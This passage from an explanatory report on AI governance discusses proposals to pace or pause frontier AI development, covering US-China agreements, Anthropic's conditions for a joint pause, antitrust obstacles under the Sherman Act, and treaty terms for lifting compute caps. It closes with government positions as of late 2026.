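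The collapse of an agreement between the United States and China would be especially dangerous after a long slowdown, because both countries could turn large stocks of chips back to training at once. Under Plan A, new American data centres would be built in Mongolia, close to China, and new Chinese ones in Canada, close to the United States. If the agreement failed, each country would destroy its exposed data centres so that the other could not seize them. Both would keep a smaller reserve of chips, in proportion to their strength before the agreement.

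This would remove capacity that would otherwise outlast the agreement, but only when the agreement ends. It also assumes that the owners would carry out the destruction in a crisis, and that Mongolia and Canada would agree to host the data centres.

### Whether one country can pace alone

Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. Lifland and colleagues expect catching up to take about a year, because China would have fewer new models and algorithms to copy. Gan gives the same figure, taken from the AI Futures Project.

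Both groups expect an international agreement to gain much more time. Lifland and colleagues think pacing alone could gain about a year, unless China chose to regulate its own companies, while an agreement could gain years or even decades. Scher and colleagues warn that an agreement between the two countries alone might last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

Lifland and colleagues also argue that racing may not protect the American lead. If companies cannot keep government hackers out, China could steal advanced models soon after Americans build them. A slower pace would give the companies time to improve their security. This is plausible if they use the time that way, but a smaller lead would still leave less time to respond to a breakout, which is the problem Gan raises.

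More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from late July 2026. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan interpret the letter as a request to build the option to slow down, which an employee could sign without wanting a slowdown now.

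### When companies agree to stop

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

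These conditions are so demanding that Anthropic could support a pause in principle without ever having to carry one out. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted by Scientific American, did not think the company was genuinely calling for a slowdown. Anthropic offered the agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, but INF Treaty inspectors looked for missiles, which are easier to tell apart than two uses of the same chip.

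Antitrust law is another obstacle to a joint pause by American companies. Such a pause resembles the cartels described earlier, because competitors agree to restrict what they produce. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they normally condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them.

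Felstead uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the risk depends on a limit's design. Under the proposal, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and tells the other developers, which pause work on similar models.

| Form of the pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate |
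| The companies formally agree to pause together | High |

Features such as verification and penalties for cheating make a pause enforceable, but they would also help a court establish that the companies had an agreement. The companies could argue that the pause was necessary for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers who had banned competitive bidding. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. Even then, a company would risk years of litigation and damages equal to three times the harm.

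Under present law, companies take on more legal risk when they agree to stricter limits. Felstead proposes a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei, quoted by The Indian Express, wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because legislation takes time. He acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

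### Raising the limit again

Under most proposals for limiting AI, the restrictions would eventually end. The parties can lift a compute cap gradually by raising it as they become more confident. Finke found that earlier treaties, including START and the Washington Naval Treaty, offer little guidance on when to lift limits. They have rules for how a country may leave, but no criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

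The conditions for ending limits that best reflect the danger are often the hardest to verify. A fixed expiry date is unambiguous, but AI may not be any safer by then, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. An absence of accidents is easy to observe, but it is weak evidence about the safety of more powerful models, and somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. Experts could judge directly whether AI has become safe enough, but governments may not accept their judgment.

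Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This postpones the hardest question, what the conditions should be, until there is more evidence, but it gives a party that wants the agreement to end a reason to reject every proposal.

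Finke would also let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Companies have built a large data centre for frontier AI in about that time, so members could leave before a country outside the agreement overtook them. If no such country existed, Finke would not recommend a right to withdraw. MIRI's draft would require a departing country to spend 12 months helping to dismantle its ability to build superintelligence, and would still allow action against it afterwards. These terms make it less attractive to leave in order to race for superintelligence, but a government that worries about being trapped may refuse to join.

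### Where governments stand

As of early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government has committed to slowing AI development. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on training.

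The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They plan to meet again no later than November. The channel could help one country explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack, but the two have not agreed on anything for inspectors to enforce.

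Amodei welcomed both steps. But InfoCom reports that he argues one company backing out of its voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public, and he wants Congress to make the rules binding. Trump has argued for lighter regulation by citing the risk that China will catch up.
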